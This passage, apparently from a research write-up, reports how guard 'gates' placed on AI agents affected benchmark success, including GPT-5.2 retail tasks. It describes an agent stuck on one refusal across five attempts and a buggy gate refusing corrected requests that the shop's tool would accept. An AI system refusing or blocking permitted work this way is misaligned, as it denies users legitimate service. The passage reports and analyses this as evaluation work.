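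Success on some tasks stayed the same or fell. In one task, the agent kept hitting the same refusal and failed all five times. With GPT-5.2, success fell on three tasks where gates had intervened. On the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in a gate that refused corrected requests the shop's own tool would have accepted. A company that controls its tools can avoid that kind of error by putting the rule in the tool itself, where it applies to every caller.
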